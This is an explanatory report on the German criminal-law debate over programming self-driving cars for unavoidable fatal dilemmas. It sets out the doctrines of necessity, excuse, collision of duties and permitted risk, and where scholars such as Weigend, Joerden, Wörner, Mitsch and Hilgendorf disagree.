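# The German criminal law debate on programming self-driving cars for unavoidable deaths, and the responses to Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers

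## What does German criminal law say about killing one person to save others?

Since the mid-2010s, criminal lawyers writing in German have argued about how a manufacturer may program a self-driving car for a crash in which somebody must die. Such crashes will be rare, but people at the manufacturer have to decide how the car will react long before anyone is in danger. This report calls those people *the programmer*, and uses *dilemma* for a traffic situation in which every course open to the car kills or seriously injures someone. Two professors of criminal law, Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers, joined the debate in January 2018 with "The Trolley Problem Reloaded", published in the journal Goltdammer's Archiv für Strafrecht. Both they and their opponents start from rules that German lawyers had worked out for human beings in emergencies.

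### Offence, unlawfulness and blame

A German court examines criminal liability in three stages. It first asks whether the conduct fits the definition of an offence, such as intentional killing. If it does, the conduct is unlawful unless the court finds a justification at the second stage, such as self-defence. If the conduct is unlawful, the court asks at the third stage whether it can blame this particular person for it. Someone with an excuse has done wrong but does not deserve punishment.

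Defendants with a justification or an excuse both go free, but the two defences differ in what they allow other people to do. Section 32 of the Criminal Code permits self-defence only against a "present unlawful attack", in the translation on the official statute portal (Gesetze im Internet, *German Criminal Code*). The victim of a justified act therefore has to put up with it, while the victim of an excused act may fight back, and others may help. Sections 26 and 27 punish people who induce or assist another's unlawful act, and under section 29 each participant answers for his own guilt. So a person who talks someone into a justified act commits no offence, but one who talks someone into an excused killing may well go to prison. This could matter a good deal in a car company, where many people contribute to one piece of software.

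### Justifications and excuses in an emergency

Section 34 of the Code contains *justifying necessity*. If there is a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, and no other way to avert it, a person may harm someone else's interest to protect himself or others. The interest he protects must be one that "substantially outweighs" the one he harms, so a tie or a slight advantage is not enough. The act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger. For example, a railwayman may send a runaway wagon into a flock of sheep to save a human being.

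*Excusing necessity*, in section 35, covers only dangers to life, limb or liberty, and only a person who saves himself, a relative or someone else close to him. Unlike justifying necessity in section 34, it does not require the interest he protects to outweigh the one he harms. The textbook example is the plank of Carneades, in which two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the stronger pushes the other off. The killing is unlawful, and the weaker sailor may resist it, but the stronger one is not punished. The excuse does not apply if the person could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because he caused it or because he stands in a special legal relationship, as a firefighter does.

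Two ideas support section 35. Kunovic, Schäfer and Thomas (2023) stress in the Freiburg teaching sheet *Übersicht* that a person in such danger is in an exceptional state of mind and cannot be expected to obey the law. Hefendehl, in *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, writes that excuses in general reduce both the wrong and the guilt until what remains no longer deserves punishment.

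Neither section covers someone who kills a few strangers to save many. Most writers accept a *supra-legal excuse* for this person, meaning one that is not written in any statute. Liane Wörner, a professor at Konstanz, explains it in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0", 2019) as an analogy to section 35 for a person in a hopeless, tragic situation whom no written excuse covers. She also sees a weakness in the analogy, because it undercuts parliament's choice to reserve section 35 for people who save themselves or those close to them. Like the excuse in section 35, the supra-legal excuse does not apply if the person caused the danger.

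Little case law supports this excuse. Courts discussed it in the late 1940s, when they tried doctors who had handed over some psychiatric patients to the Nazi killing programme and claimed that this had saved the others. In many cases the claim turned out to be a lie. Where the courts could not rule out a real conflict, they occasionally left the doctor unpunished. The Federal Court of Justice, now the highest criminal court, has made no such decision.

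The rule on *collision of duties* is also unwritten. Suppose a father sees his two children drowning and can reach only one. He has a duty to save each, but the law cannot demand the impossible, so he does no punishable wrong by failing to save the other. According to a 2025 overview from the University of Tübingen, the prevailing view is that this is a justification. If a person has two duties to act of equal weight and can perform only one, failing to perform the other is not unlawful. Duties to refrain are less likely to collide, because a person can usually fulfil all of them by doing nothing. Whether they can ever collide is disputed, and Thomas Weigend's solution for the programmer depends on the answer.

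### The switchman

German lawyers test all these rules against a case that Hans Welzel published in 1951, building on an earlier version by Karl Engisch. A goods wagon is racing downhill towards a passenger train, where it would kill many people. A railway official sees it coming and, at the last minute, diverts it onto the only siding. As the official foresaw, it kills three workers who are unloading another wagon there.

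Wörner applies the three stages to the case. The official has committed the offence of intentional killing under section 212 three times. His good motive makes no difference at this stage, because he knew the wagon would kill the workers.

He cannot claim self-defence, since nobody is attacking anybody. He meets some of the conditions of section 34, because the danger to the passengers was present and the siding offered the only way to avert it. But section 34 also requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the other, and on the prevailing view he may not compare human lives, either by quality (track workers against travellers) or by quantity (Wörner's figures are fifty against three). Section 34 therefore does not justify the killing. He cannot rely on a collision of duties either, because his duty not to kill the workers and his duty to act for the passengers, if he has one,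 are not of equal rank.

Section 35 would excuse him from blame if his wife were on the train, but the passengers are strangers. On the majority view, the supra-legal excuse applies, so he is not punished. His act is still unlawful, so the workers could have used force to keep him from the switch.

If the switchman had left the switch alone, he would have acted lawfully, even though many more people would have died. According to Wörner, this is true even if his job made him a guarantor, a person with a legal duty to protect the passengers. The law cannot reasonably require him to protect them by killing people who have nothing to do with the danger.

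Lawyers usually defend this result with three arguments. One is that lives cannot be weighed against each other. Wörner bases it on the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, and uses an example from Jan Joerden, another participant in the debate. If lives could be weighed, doctors could take the heart, lungs, kidneys and liver of a healthy person to save five patients. But the ban on weighing also means that three lives do not outweigh fifty, so by itself it does not explain why the official must leave the switch alone instead of choosing freely.

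When the choices are otherwise equal, omitting takes priority over acting. Joerden varies the switchman case so that a wagon carrying five people is rolling towards a munitions train, and throwing the switch would send it into five track workers instead. The official must still do nothing. Wörner explains that he should not play fate, and that German law, in the tradition of Kant, judges conduct first by duties and only second, if at all, by consequences. Anyone who puts consequences first will find this the weakest part of the doctrine, because who dies depends on how the switch was already set.

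Lawyers add that the workers on the siding were safe, and that a person's secured position deserves more protection than someone else's mere chance of rescue. This argument also helps where acting and omitting are hard to tell apart. A doctor who takes a patient off a ventilator to give it to a newcomer could be described as acting or as just stopping treatment. Under either description, the first patient has the stronger claim because they were already on the ventilator.

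### The hijacked aircraft

If hijackers mean to crash an aircraft into a building, the passengers are already in danger, and everyone on board will probably die within minutes, whatever the state does. The case therefore tests whether the ban on sacrificing people protects even those who seem beyond saving.

The German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use to kill people. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain brought a constitutional complaint, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation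 Security Act void* (2006). The court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck the provision down on two grounds. The federation had no power to pass it, because the constitution does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The provision also violated the right to life in conjunction with human dignity, insofar as it allowed the killing of innocent people on board.

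The judges based their reasoning on dignity on the fact that the crew and passengers are already helpless in the hands of the hijackers. A state that shoots them down uses their deaths as a means to save others, and so treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation. The judges rejected the argument that these people are doomed anyway, replying that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. They added, drawing on evidence from associations of pilots and cabin crew, that people on the ground can rarely know what is happening on board, and so can rarely be sure that the passengers will die. The judges also dismissed the idea that anyone who boards a plane consents to its being shot down, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction".

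The judges treated the hijackers differently. The state does not turn a person into an object by holding him responsible for an attack that he started in order to kill others and could stop at any moment. Dignity would therefore not have barred shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board. Section 14(3) was void for that case too, but only because the federation lacked the power to enact it.

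The Federal Constitutional Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who orders or carries out a shooting without legal authority. It decided only that the legislature may not authorise such a killing or classify it as lawful. Most criminal lawyers think this also settles how to read section 34. That seems right where the state does the shooting, because parliament enacted section 34 and can hardly use a general provision to permit what it may not permit specifically. It is less certain that the ruling also limits what section 34 permits private people to do, since the judges were concerned with what a state may do to those it has to protect. A criminal court could still excuse the pilot without contradicting the judgment, because an excuse leaves the shooting unlawful.

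### Five young people, a mother and her child

Wörner applies the problem to road traffic. Five young people suddenly run in front of a self-driving car while traffic is coming the other way. The car calculates that it will kill all five unless it swerves to the right, where it is bound to run over and kill a mother and her child.

Suppose first that a human being is driving. He may brake and stay in his lane, and he acts lawfully even if the five die, provided he was not at fault for the emergency. He may not swerve, because he would intentionally kill two people who were in no danger, and under section 34 five lives do not outweigh two. If he does swerve, he has a good chance of being excused. The prevailing view would grant him the supra-legal excuse for saving the five. Section 35 would excuse him if his own life were at stake or if one of the five were his daughter. He would lose the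 supra-legal excuse if he could not stop because he had been driving much too fast, an example Wörner takes from Armin Engländer. In practice, a driver in this position reacts by reflex, and a court would seldom have to decide these questions.

The railway switchman comes upon a danger he had no part in creating, whereas the driver set the car in motion himself. It therefore sounds strange to say that the driver lets fate take its course when he runs into five people. Wörner still regards the example as the classic switchman situation, because only swerving endangers people who were not at risk before.

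### Who wrote when

The debate about the programmer took shape within about five years. In 2014 Sabine Gless and Weigend published an article on criminal law and "intelligent agents", in which they considered, among other things, whether a machine could be guilty of a crime. Engländer's article on self-driving cars in dilemmas followed in 2016. In 2017 Eric Hilgendorf edited a volume with papers by Joerden, Frank Schuster and himself, and Weigend published an article on necessity and self-driving cars. That year an ethics commission set up by the Federal Ministry of Transport also issued twenty rules for automated driving. Hörnle and Wohlers published their article, which favoured letting the car spare the larger number, in January 2018. Wolfgang Mitsch also wrote on the subject that year, and Wörner's article appeared in its journal's first issue of 2019.

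Engländer (2016) and Weigend (2017) wrote before Hörnle and Wohlers, so their articles are part of the debate the two later joined, not replies to them. Wörner could have replied to them, but she was responding to the claim, made mainly by Weigend, that a programmer faces conflicting duties to refrain. She mentions Hörnle and Wohlers only in footnotes.

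## Do the rules for a human driver also bind the programmer?

A human driver who swerves into the mother and child to save the five young people acts unlawfully, though a court will probably excuse him. The programmer makes the same decision in advance, perhaps years before the crash, for people who don't know they will be in it. Engländer, Joerden and Wörner think the driver's rules also bind the programmer, but Weigend, Schuster and Hilgendorf think the programmer's situation is too different for those rules to apply.

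### The case for the same rules

In *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, Mitsch (2018) quotes Engländer's rule that a manufacturer must program the car not to avert a danger to its user's life by sacrificing another road user's life. Engländer allows an exception if the other person caused the danger. He bases it on *defensive necessity*, which permits greater harm to the source of a danger than to a bystander. For example, if a motorcyclist cuts in and forces the car towards a wall, the exception might allow the car to hit the motorcyclist instead.

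In this wording the rule covers only conflicts between the user and other people, and the user is not at risk in the example of the five young people. But the same reasoning applies. If a manufacturer may not sacrifice a bystander to save a customer, it is hard to see why he could sacrifice the mother and child to save five strangers. The exception would not permit this, since the mother and child did nothing to cause the danger.

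Joerden argues the point at greater length in a chapter of Hilgendorf's *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017). In his example, a car with five people in it rolls out of a garage exit, and the self-driving car cannot brake in time. It could still steer onto the footpath, where a child is playing. A human driver would have to carry on towards the five, so Joerden considers it permissible to program the car to do the same. He rejects a program that kills the child, because a human driver who chose that course would act unlawfully and at most be excused. He sees no reason to build an unlawful choice into a machine when a lawful one is available.

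He supports the comparison by asking what other people at the scene could do. The five could not lawfully save themselves at the child's expense, even if they had the means. The child's father could use force against the self-driving car, because section 228 of the Civil Code allows people to defend themselves and others against a dangerous thing. This confirms that the child has a right not to be run over. It does not settle whether the five have an equally strong right against the manufacturer, as Schuster and Weigend believe they do.

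In Joerden's variant of the switchman case, there are five people in the wagon and five workers on the track. Because the numbers are equal, only the priority of omitting over acting stops the switchman from choosing freely, and Joerden thinks that most Anglo-American criminal lawyers would let him choose. The dispute depends on this priority, because someone who wants to free the programmer from the driver's rules can reject it while accepting that all lives are equal.

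To defend it, Joerden imagines a heart surgeon who kills a patient to transplant the heart into his own dying son. If the surgeon's duty not to kill the patient and his duty to save his son ranked equally, he could choose between them. Joerden also points to section 13(2) of the Criminal Code, which lets a court reduce the sentence when someone commits an offence by omission. The surgeon example is strong, but he can obey the ban on killing by leaving the patient alone, an option Schuster says the programmer lacks.

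### A programmer who always acts

Schuster's chapter in the same volume replies to Joerden, and he says that his task was to take the side of the new technology. He had already presented the main argument in a conference talk, *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* (2016). He argues that the switchman can leave the switch as it is, but the programmer acts whatever he decides. If the car brakes, stays in its lane and kills the five young people, it does so because he programmed it that way, so Schuster considers this killing by an act, just as if the car had swerved.

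He adds that "straight on" is not always clear. In a bend, the car could follow the lane or let centrifugal force carry it into the field. A human driver who only brakes may be said to leave things as they are, but the programmer has to choose one of these paths in advance.

Schuster also doubts that anyone has a secured position when the programmer writes the code. The workers on the siding were safe when the official reached for the switch, but at the time of programming, any given person might later be the lone pedestrian or a member of the group. Joerden, replying to two philosophers who had made a similar point, compares the programmer to someone who plants a time bomb and is guilty of intentional killing even though he does not know who will walk past.

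The comparison with the bomber shows that a killer need not know his victim, but it does not help to choose between two groups of unknown people, because the bomber saves nobody. A better answer to Schuster is that the program selects people by where they are. A programmer who programs the car to swerve knows that it will hit someone who was safe until then, even if he does not know who.

Wörner reports Hilgendorf's objection that the switchman only applies rules, whereas the programmer makes them to reduce overall risk. She replies that the programmer has to apply the law like everyone else. Only parliament could permit him to sacrifice bystanders, and it failed when it tried something similar in the Aviation Security Act. She is right that writing software does not give anyone the powers of a legislature, but this does not answer Schuster, who argues from the existing law on acts and omissions.

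### Two prohibitions of equal rank

If the programmer kills by an act in either case, he seems to face two prohibitions and can obey only one. Weigend takes this view in *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?* (2017) ("Emergency law for self-driving cars?"). Wörner quotes his statement that the programmer may not program the car either to kill X or to run over the pedestrian Y. Weigend describes this as a collision of two duties to refrain, which are still hypothetical because the crash lies in the future. If the duties rank equally, the programmer is in the same position as the father with two drowning children, and goes unpunished whichever duty he breaks.

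The programmer could then lawfully have the car stay in its lane and kill the five, or have it swerve and kill the mother and child. The numbers make no difference. A collision of duties would allow the programmer to spare the larger group, but a manufacturer who chose to spare the two would also go unpunished. Showing that the car ought to save the five would require a further argument.

Wörner writes that, according to Weigend, the programmer could "therefore" use a random generator to determine who dies. She cites the same page of his article as for the two prohibitions but does not quote him on this point. The word "therefore" suggests that she is drawing a conclusion, so the random generator is best treated as her reading of Weigend. The inference is fair, because if both outcomes are lawful, a lottery between them should be too.

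The idea was in circulation before Weigend wrote, and Schuster cites an August 2014 article in the newspaper Die Zeit for it. Wörner lists Schuster as a supporter of Weigend's solution, but Schuster was not enthusiastic about the random generator. In his slides he puts a question mark beside it and describes saving as many people as possible as "better". In his chapter he writes that the generator's decisions would resemble the unpredictable reactions of a human driver and be no better.

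Joerden would accept a lottery between two equally suitable patients who need the same donor heart, since a doctor may lawfully give it to either. He rejects a lottery for the car, comparing it to letting chance determine whether an autopilot drives through a town at 50 or 100 kilometres an hour. The comparison works only if swerving is unlawful, and Weigend disputes that it is.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that two prohibitions never collide, and Joerden agrees. The usual counterexample is a driver going the wrong way on a motorway, who may not drive on, stop, turn round, reverse or leave the road between exits. Joerden answers that if the driver does nothing, he obeys all of these prohibitions except the one against driving on. To obey that one, he has to take his foot off the accelerator and apply the brake, so it is really a duty to act.

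Schuster has a better counterexample, based on the crowd disaster at the 2010 Love Parade. The crowd pushes someone forward so that he cannot stand still and has to tread on one of two people who have fallen in front of him. Schuster thinks it would be wrong to call the step an unlawful attack. He is less sure that the person underfoot must put up with it, and he considers avoiding that result by treating the conduct as outside the definition of the offence. The example makes it plausible that prohibitions can collide for someone who has no choice but to move, but it helps the programmer only if he is in the same position.

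### Obeying both prohibitions by not programming

Wörner argues that the programmer's duties not to kill the five and not to kill the mother and child do not conflict, because the programmer can fulfil them all by not programming. But saving the five requires giving the car commands such as "brake hard" or "swerve", so the duty to save them is a duty to act. That duty yields to the ban on killing the mother and child, because in this situation the command to swerve right amounts to a command to kill them.

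Schuster anticipated the objection. He concedes that the programmer lacks the option of doing nothing only while he continues his work, and that, unlike the man in the crowd, he could refuse to work on such software. Schuster replies that refusing would gain nothing, because about three thousand people would still die on German roads each year and, at best, other countries would develop the technology. These are good reasons for building the cars, but they do not show that the programmer cannot avoid the conflict, and Schuster leaves open whether the collision of duties applies.

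Wörner's reply depends on what "not programming" means. If it means not writing the software at all, the programmer does obey every prohibition. But then the argument leads to a ban on self-driving cars, since any of them might end up in a dilemma. Wörner does not want a ban, and thinks the loss of safety would be too great. Joerden writes that the programmer must ultimately refrain from programming "such autopilots". He may mean only those that would swerve into the child, but the phrase could cover every car with a rule for dilemmas. Mitsch observes that lawyers do not question whether self-driving cars should be allowed in principle. He asks those who rely on section 34 to explain why giving up the cars is not another way of averting the danger.

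"Not programming" could also mean building the car and leaving out only the command to swerve, which Wörner calls the lawful alternative. But if five people run in front of the car and it brakes in its lane, it does so because somebody wrote software to detect obstacles, brake and follow the lane. Without a special rule for dilemmas, these general instructions determine who dies. Susanne Beck, another contributor to Hilgendorf's volume, treats deliberately omitting such a rule as one of the choices available in advance. Wörner herself writes that the lawful algorithm would have to "steer" the car into the five young people, which is hard to describe as doing nothing.

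So her reply holds for a programmer who could still withdraw, but not for a manufacturer who puts the car on the road. The manufacturer has to give the car some default behaviour, and knows that this behaviour will sometimes kill people.

The driver's rules could still apply to the programmer for another reason. A human driver has also set his car in motion, yet lawyers treat staying in the lane as an omission, a failure to swerve. Joerden likewise says that if a self-driving car carries on and kills the five, they die by omission. On this view, the car's ordinary course endangers the five, while only a special manoeuvre endangers the mother and child, and that difference is decisive regardless of who wrote which command. This is a better basis for Wörner's result than the claim that the programmer can do nothing. But it works only where the car has an ordinary course, so it gives no clear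 answer in Schuster's bend case.

Mitsch points out a difficulty that favours judging the program by the moment of the crash. Section 34 requires a present danger, and there is none while the programmer is at work. The programmer himself creates the danger for the people the car will later steer towards. On the prevailing view, anyone who claims a justification must also have known of the circumstances that justify the act, and the programmer has only imagined them. Applied strictly, these requirements would rule out section 34 even for a program that makes the car crash through a garden fence to avoid a child, a result nobody in the debate wants.

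Weigend's solution draws on the criminal lawyer Ulfrid Neumann, who classifies duties by their aims. Sparing the five and sparing the mother and child then count as two rescues of equal rank. Wörner also objects that this makes the consequences decisive, so that the original switchman could choose freely in the case of five against five. Her objection is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Neumann, but it does not affect Schuster's argument, because the switchman can leave the switch alone.

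### What a car cannot detect

Even if the driver's rules apply, a programmer has to turn them into instructions that a car can follow. Engländer's exception works only if the car can detect who caused the danger, and Weigend doubts that it can. In a passage that Mitsch quotes, Weigend imagines a man in the car's path who may be drunk through his own fault, may have had a heart attack, or may be a police officer on duty. He thinks the sensors will hardly be able to distinguish these cases, and concludes that nobody can write the conditions of defensive necessity into the program.

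Volker Erb, who wrote a leading commentary on section 34, goes further in another passage that Mitsch quotes. Weighing interests under section 34 also involves judging how far each person is responsible for the emergency. In 2017, Erb considered it utopian to expect a computer to make such legal judgements, since a machine that could do so could in principle replace judges and prosecutors. A prediction that old about the limits of computers should carry little weight now. Weigend's point has held up better, because even a very capable system cannot judge facts that its sensors do not pick up in the second or so before a crash.

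Mitsch regards this as the most serious weakness in the debate and criticises Engländer for overlooking it. He thinks other facts, such as consent, can matter even more than who caused the danger. In his example, a self-driving car is heading for an obstacle, and the impact could kill its occupants. It can pass on the left, where it would hit a young woman, or on the right, where it would hit her four-year-old child, who has run after a ball. The mother signals desperately that the car should hit her and spare the child.

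A human driver could see the mother's offer and respond to it. If she was only injured, her consent would justify the injury. If she died, Mitsch would justify the killing by combining her consent with necessity, even though section 216 of the Code punishes killing at the victim's request. Hitting the child would be unlawful even if the child was only injured and the occupants would otherwise have died. Section 34 applies only if there is no other way to avert the danger, and the mother has offered one. A program that compares only the number of people and the severity of their injuries would not take her offer into account.

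His other example is self-defence. Suppose an attacker stands on one side of the road and his victim on the other, and the car must hit one of them. Section 32 justifies running over the attacker, because it allows people to defend others as well as themselves. But the car would have to distinguish an armed robber from a police officer making a lawful arrest. Even then, the answer might change if the victim had deliberately provoked the attack, or if the attacker was mentally ill.

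A human driver would often miss these facts too, since he usually reacts by reflex. The objection is also much stronger against Engländer's exception than against Joerden's basic rule. A car that never swerves into bystanders does not need to detect who is drunk, who consents or who is attacking whom. But it will sometimes fail to rescue people when the law would have permitted it. In Mitsch's first example, its occupants might die hitting the obstacle, although the mother's consent would have allowed the car to save them.

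## Can programmers be punished for a death the car was programmed to cause?

Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to steer into the smaller group, and one of them kills the mother and her child. To charge the programmer, a prosecutor has to go through the same three stages as in the switchman case. But the programmer did his work before the crash, perhaps years before, and this gap in time complicates every stage.

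### Intentional killing

Sander and Hollering took the most severe view in a 2017 article in the *Neue Zeitschrift für Strafrecht*. According to Mitsch, they think a fatal dilemma may well make someone guilty of murder or intentional killing under sections 211 and 212 of the Code. Wörner reads them as wanting to ban self-driving cars altogether, because they see no satisfactory way of resolving dilemmas. But their warning against "hasty approval", which Mitsch quotes, sounds more like a call for delay.

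A charge of intentional killing is plausible, because German law does not require a killer to want the death. He need only foresee it as possible and accept it, and the programmer has written a command for exactly this situation. Hilgendorf nevertheless denies that manufacturers and programmers act with intent. He concedes that fatal accidents are statistically almost certain, but argues that nobody knows in advance when and where they will happen or who will die. Joerden's comparison with a time bomb answers this well. Unlike the bomber, the programmer hopes that the situation will never arise. That hope may persuade a court that he did not accept the deaths, but this is a question of evidence, and the command itself would be evidence against him.

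### When would an attempt begin?

If the death is an intentional killing, an attempt must have begun at some point before it, and Mitsch complains that nobody had asked when. Under section 22 of the Code, an attempt begins when a person takes the immediate step towards committing the offence. If writing the software is that step, the programmer is guilty of attempted killing even if none of the cars ever meets a dilemma. If it is not, the attempt must begin later, when the programmer may already have left the company, and Mitsch asks at what point the car's movement could count as that step.

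Mitsch adds that section 30 might apply even earlier. Among other things, it punishes people who agree to commit a serious crime. A development team that meets and agrees on a rule for dilemmas would fit this description well.

He leaves these questions open. They do not refute the charge, because a court could avoid the strangest results by dating the attempt to the moment when the car heads for its victim. But if the attempt began with the programming, Sander and Hollering's view could make whole departments guilty of attempted killing on the day they finished the software, although almost everyone in the debate thinks that building the cars should be legal.

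### A justification without an emergency

At the second stage, the programmer might invoke justifying necessity. On the prevailing view, this fails anyway in the case of the mother and child. But the gap in time also causes difficulties where the balance of interests favours the programmer, for example if the car injures a pedestrian to save its occupants' lives.

Mitsch's objection that no danger is present while the programmer is at work is less serious than it looks, because the death has not happened by then either. A court that relies on the later crash to establish the death could also rely on it to establish the danger.

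The requirement that the programmer knew of the emergency is harder to satisfy. Mitsch explains that it matters because perceiving the danger prompts a person to act and allows him to do no more than the situation requires. The car will detect some of the facts, such as how many people are standing on each side, but it is doubtful whether its data can replace human perception. Hilgendorf discusses the related case of a machine that misinterprets its data. Given the state of artificial intelligence when he wrote, he thinks it better not to apply the law on mistakes to machines, because concepts such as guilt hardly fit them. By the same reasoning, correct sensor data would not give the programmer the knowledge he lacks.

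Mitsch also asks whether the car's manoeuvre would be an adequate means of averting the danger, as section 34 requires. The textbook example is taking someone's blood by force to save another person's life. Many lawyers consider this unlawful even though a life outweighs a little blood, because the law should not oblige anyone to put up with it. Mitsch thinks these lawyers have to explain why a pedestrian should put up with being injured for the people in the car.

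### Why the excuses fail

Someone who programs the car to swerve into the mother and child does not have the human driver's excuse under Section 35, because he is saving strangers. Even if his own daughter was later one of the five, he was not protecting her from a present danger when he wrote the code.

The supra-legal excuse covers the rescue of strangers, but Wörner limits it to a person who acts in a tragic situation under extreme psychological pressure. Hilgendorf also bases the excuse on psychological pressure, and writes that the pressure to save the larger number grows with the number of lives at stake. The programmer may feel that the larger number matters, but he is planning calmly for a situation that may never arise, and he has time to think, take legal advice and choose a different rule. If, as Mitsch says, he has created the danger himself, that is another reason to refuse him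 the excuse.

The law therefore treats the programmer more harshly than a driver who makes the same choice. The program also saves five people, which could count towards an excuse, since on Hefendehl's account an excuse depends partly on a reduction in the wrong. But an excuse also requires reduced guilt, and a considered decision offers little reason to find it. Programmers therefore need a defence at an earlier stage than excuse.

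### Hilgendorf's way out

Hilgendorf appeals to *permitted risk*, the doctrine that a person who runs a generally useful and properly controlled activity is not responsible for the harm it causes. He treats whether the killing is lawful as a separate question from whether the manufacturer did anything wrong by building the system.

He is strict about lawfulness. In Hilgendorf's example, a car is racing towards three people lying badly injured on the road after an accident, while a fourth leans against a post at the roadside. He considers it unlawful to kill the fourth person to save the three, and would do so even if 100,000 lives were at stake. But he also considers it unlawful to run over the three. He rejects Joerden's view that a car which drives straight on merely omits to swerve, replying that a marksman can usually aim past his target, yet nobody describes the shot as a failure to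 miss.

If every available course is unlawful, the programmer still needs to know which to choose. Hilgendorf proposes a "gradation in wrong", under which the programmer must minimize the number of innocent victims. Suppose three children jump in front of a car in a narrow street. The car will hit all three if it goes straight, two if it steers right, and one if it steers left. All three were in the same danger from the start, so Hilgendorf would require the car to steer left.

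Hilgendorf does not apply this to the man at the roadside. Only the three people on the road were in danger, and swerving would redistribute the chances of survival at the man's expense, so the car must drive on. In the case of the five young people, Hilgendorf's rule thus leads to the same program as Joerden's and Wörner's, and the car may not swerve into the mother and child.

His treatment of the car's own occupants is less clear. He writes that the manufacturer may protect them "under all circumstances", except where they and the other people are in equal danger. Taken literally, this would let the car kill a pedestrian to save its driver, but his ban on redistributing chances rules that out. He gives a narrower example, in which a car heading for a group of people on the road need not destroy itself by steering into a concrete pillar.

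Hilgendorf applies the idea of permitted risk only to the manufacturer. The criminal lawyer Karl Binding wrote in 1919 that the more indispensable an action is, the more risk a person may take in performing it. Airbags and seat belts occasionally kill people, but nobody holds the makers responsible if they made them as safe as the technology allowed. Hilgendorf wants to treat collision-avoidance systems the same way. The manufacturer must do everything technically possible and reasonable to prevent harm, and keep monitoring, maintaining and improving the system after the sale. It may not create more risk than the benefit requires. Following the industry's technical rules is not always enough because, as Brian Valerius notes in another chapter of Hilgendorf's volume, they may lag behind the technology.

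A manufacturer who meets these conditions and programs the car by Hilgendorf's rules is not negligent. Hilgendorf considers the later killing unlawful, but he sees no wrongful conduct in building and installing the system. The programmer goes unpunished because he acted with due care. Hilgendorf's gradation of wrongs only determines which program to write and does not reduce the programmer's sentence. A manufacturer whose cars swerve into bystanders cannot rely on this defence.

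Wörner attributes to Hilgendorf the argument that the programmer makes rules instead of applying them, which would even give the programmer a justification. But in his 2017 chapter, Hilgendorf expressly rejects any justification for killing an innocent person. Schuster's 2016 talk comes closer to the argument Wörner describes. He stressed that the programmer is making the car less dangerous for everyone, not dealing with a concrete emergency or particular people. He asked whether this means that the law should not attribute the death to the programmer, but did not assert that it does.

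Hilgendorf had recommended permitted risk to a committee of the Bavarian parliament as early as October 2015. He returned to the subject in 2018 in an overview, *Automatisiertes Fahren und Recht*, in *Juristische Arbeitsblätter*, and in an article on dilemmas and the ban on offsetting lives in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*. In the abstract of a 2020 handbook entry, *Automatisiertes Fahren als Herausforderung für Ethik und Rechtswissenschaft*, he lists decisions of life against life among the questions that lawyers and ethicists still have to resolve or at least clarify. He also asks how much risk society is prepared to accept on the roads. He had already written in 2017 that society has to negotiate which risks it permits, so this question is not evidence that he changed his mind.

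### How far does permitted risk reach?

Mitsch thinks the doctrine is right. He counts Beck, Gless and Weigend, Schuster, and Hörnle and Wohlers among its supporters, and Engländer, Erb, Joerden, and Sander and Hollering among its opponents.

Engländer's position is more complicated than this list suggests. According to Hilgendorf, Engländer accepts permitted risk only if the activity is generally useful and the person could not have prevented the harm in the individual case without giving up the activity altogether. Engländer finds that the car's user does not meet the second condition, because different programming could easily have prevented the death. Hilgendorf objects that only the manufacturer can change the program. He also finds it inconsistent that Engländer accepts permitted risk for the manufacturer a few pages later.

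Wörner's reading may reconcile the two passages. She writes that Engländer applies permitted risk to the manufacturer where the car does not swerve. If the car swerves into a bystander, the manufacturer could have prevented that death by programming it to stay in its lane. If the car stays in its lane and someone dies, no lawful program would have saved that person, and the manufacturer could have prevented the death only by not building the car. On this reading, Engländer's second condition is met in one case but not the other. The reading does not resolve Hilgendorf's objection about the user, who cannot reprogram the car.

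Wörner herself thinks that permitted risk does not resolve a dilemma. She compares the programmer with people whom the law already allows to act on uncertain facts, such as a doctor who treats an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would consent. The programmer also has to decide without knowing the facts, in his case those of a future crash. But in the accepted cases there is good reason not to punish, and the ordinary rules would produce an unsatisfactory result. Wörner sees nothing unsatisfactory in the rule that the programmer may not sacrifice the mother and child. If the car stays in its lane, she considers the doctrine unnecessary because the programmer has chosen the lawful alternative.

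If the instructions are correct but the car wrongly detects a dilemma or misses a way out, Wörner would ask whether the programmer could have prevented the error. If not, permitted risk may protect him, since giving up the cars would mean losing too much safety. She considers a similar answer for cases where the car is programmed to avoid everyone in a group but fails to do so. She expects such errors to be more common in practice than real dilemmas. One of her examples of sensor failure is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the system mistook a white lorry trailer for an overhead advertising sign.

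Her distinction exposes a weakness in the comparison with airbags. The maker of an airbag does not decide whom it will kill and would remove the danger if he could, whereas the programmer in Hilgendorf's case of the three children decides that the car will hit the child on the left. Hilgendorf can reply that some child will be hit under any program, and that this program causes the least harm. But he presents permitted risk as a limit on negligence, so the defence works only if the programmer did not act with intent. If the comparison with the bomber is right, Hilgendorf would have to turn permitted risk into a rule about attribution, as Engländer does, so that it also covered intentional killing.

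Wörner would leave any rule for sacrificing bystanders to parliament, but the judgment on the Aviation Security Act makes it doubtful that even parliament could make one. Parliament passed an Autonomous Driving Act in 2021, but Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Hilgendorf had suggested that a state authority under democratic supervision should test and approve such algorithms before the cars go on sale. Such an authority could decide how many detection errors are acceptable, but it could not permit a killing that the constitution forbids parliament to permit.

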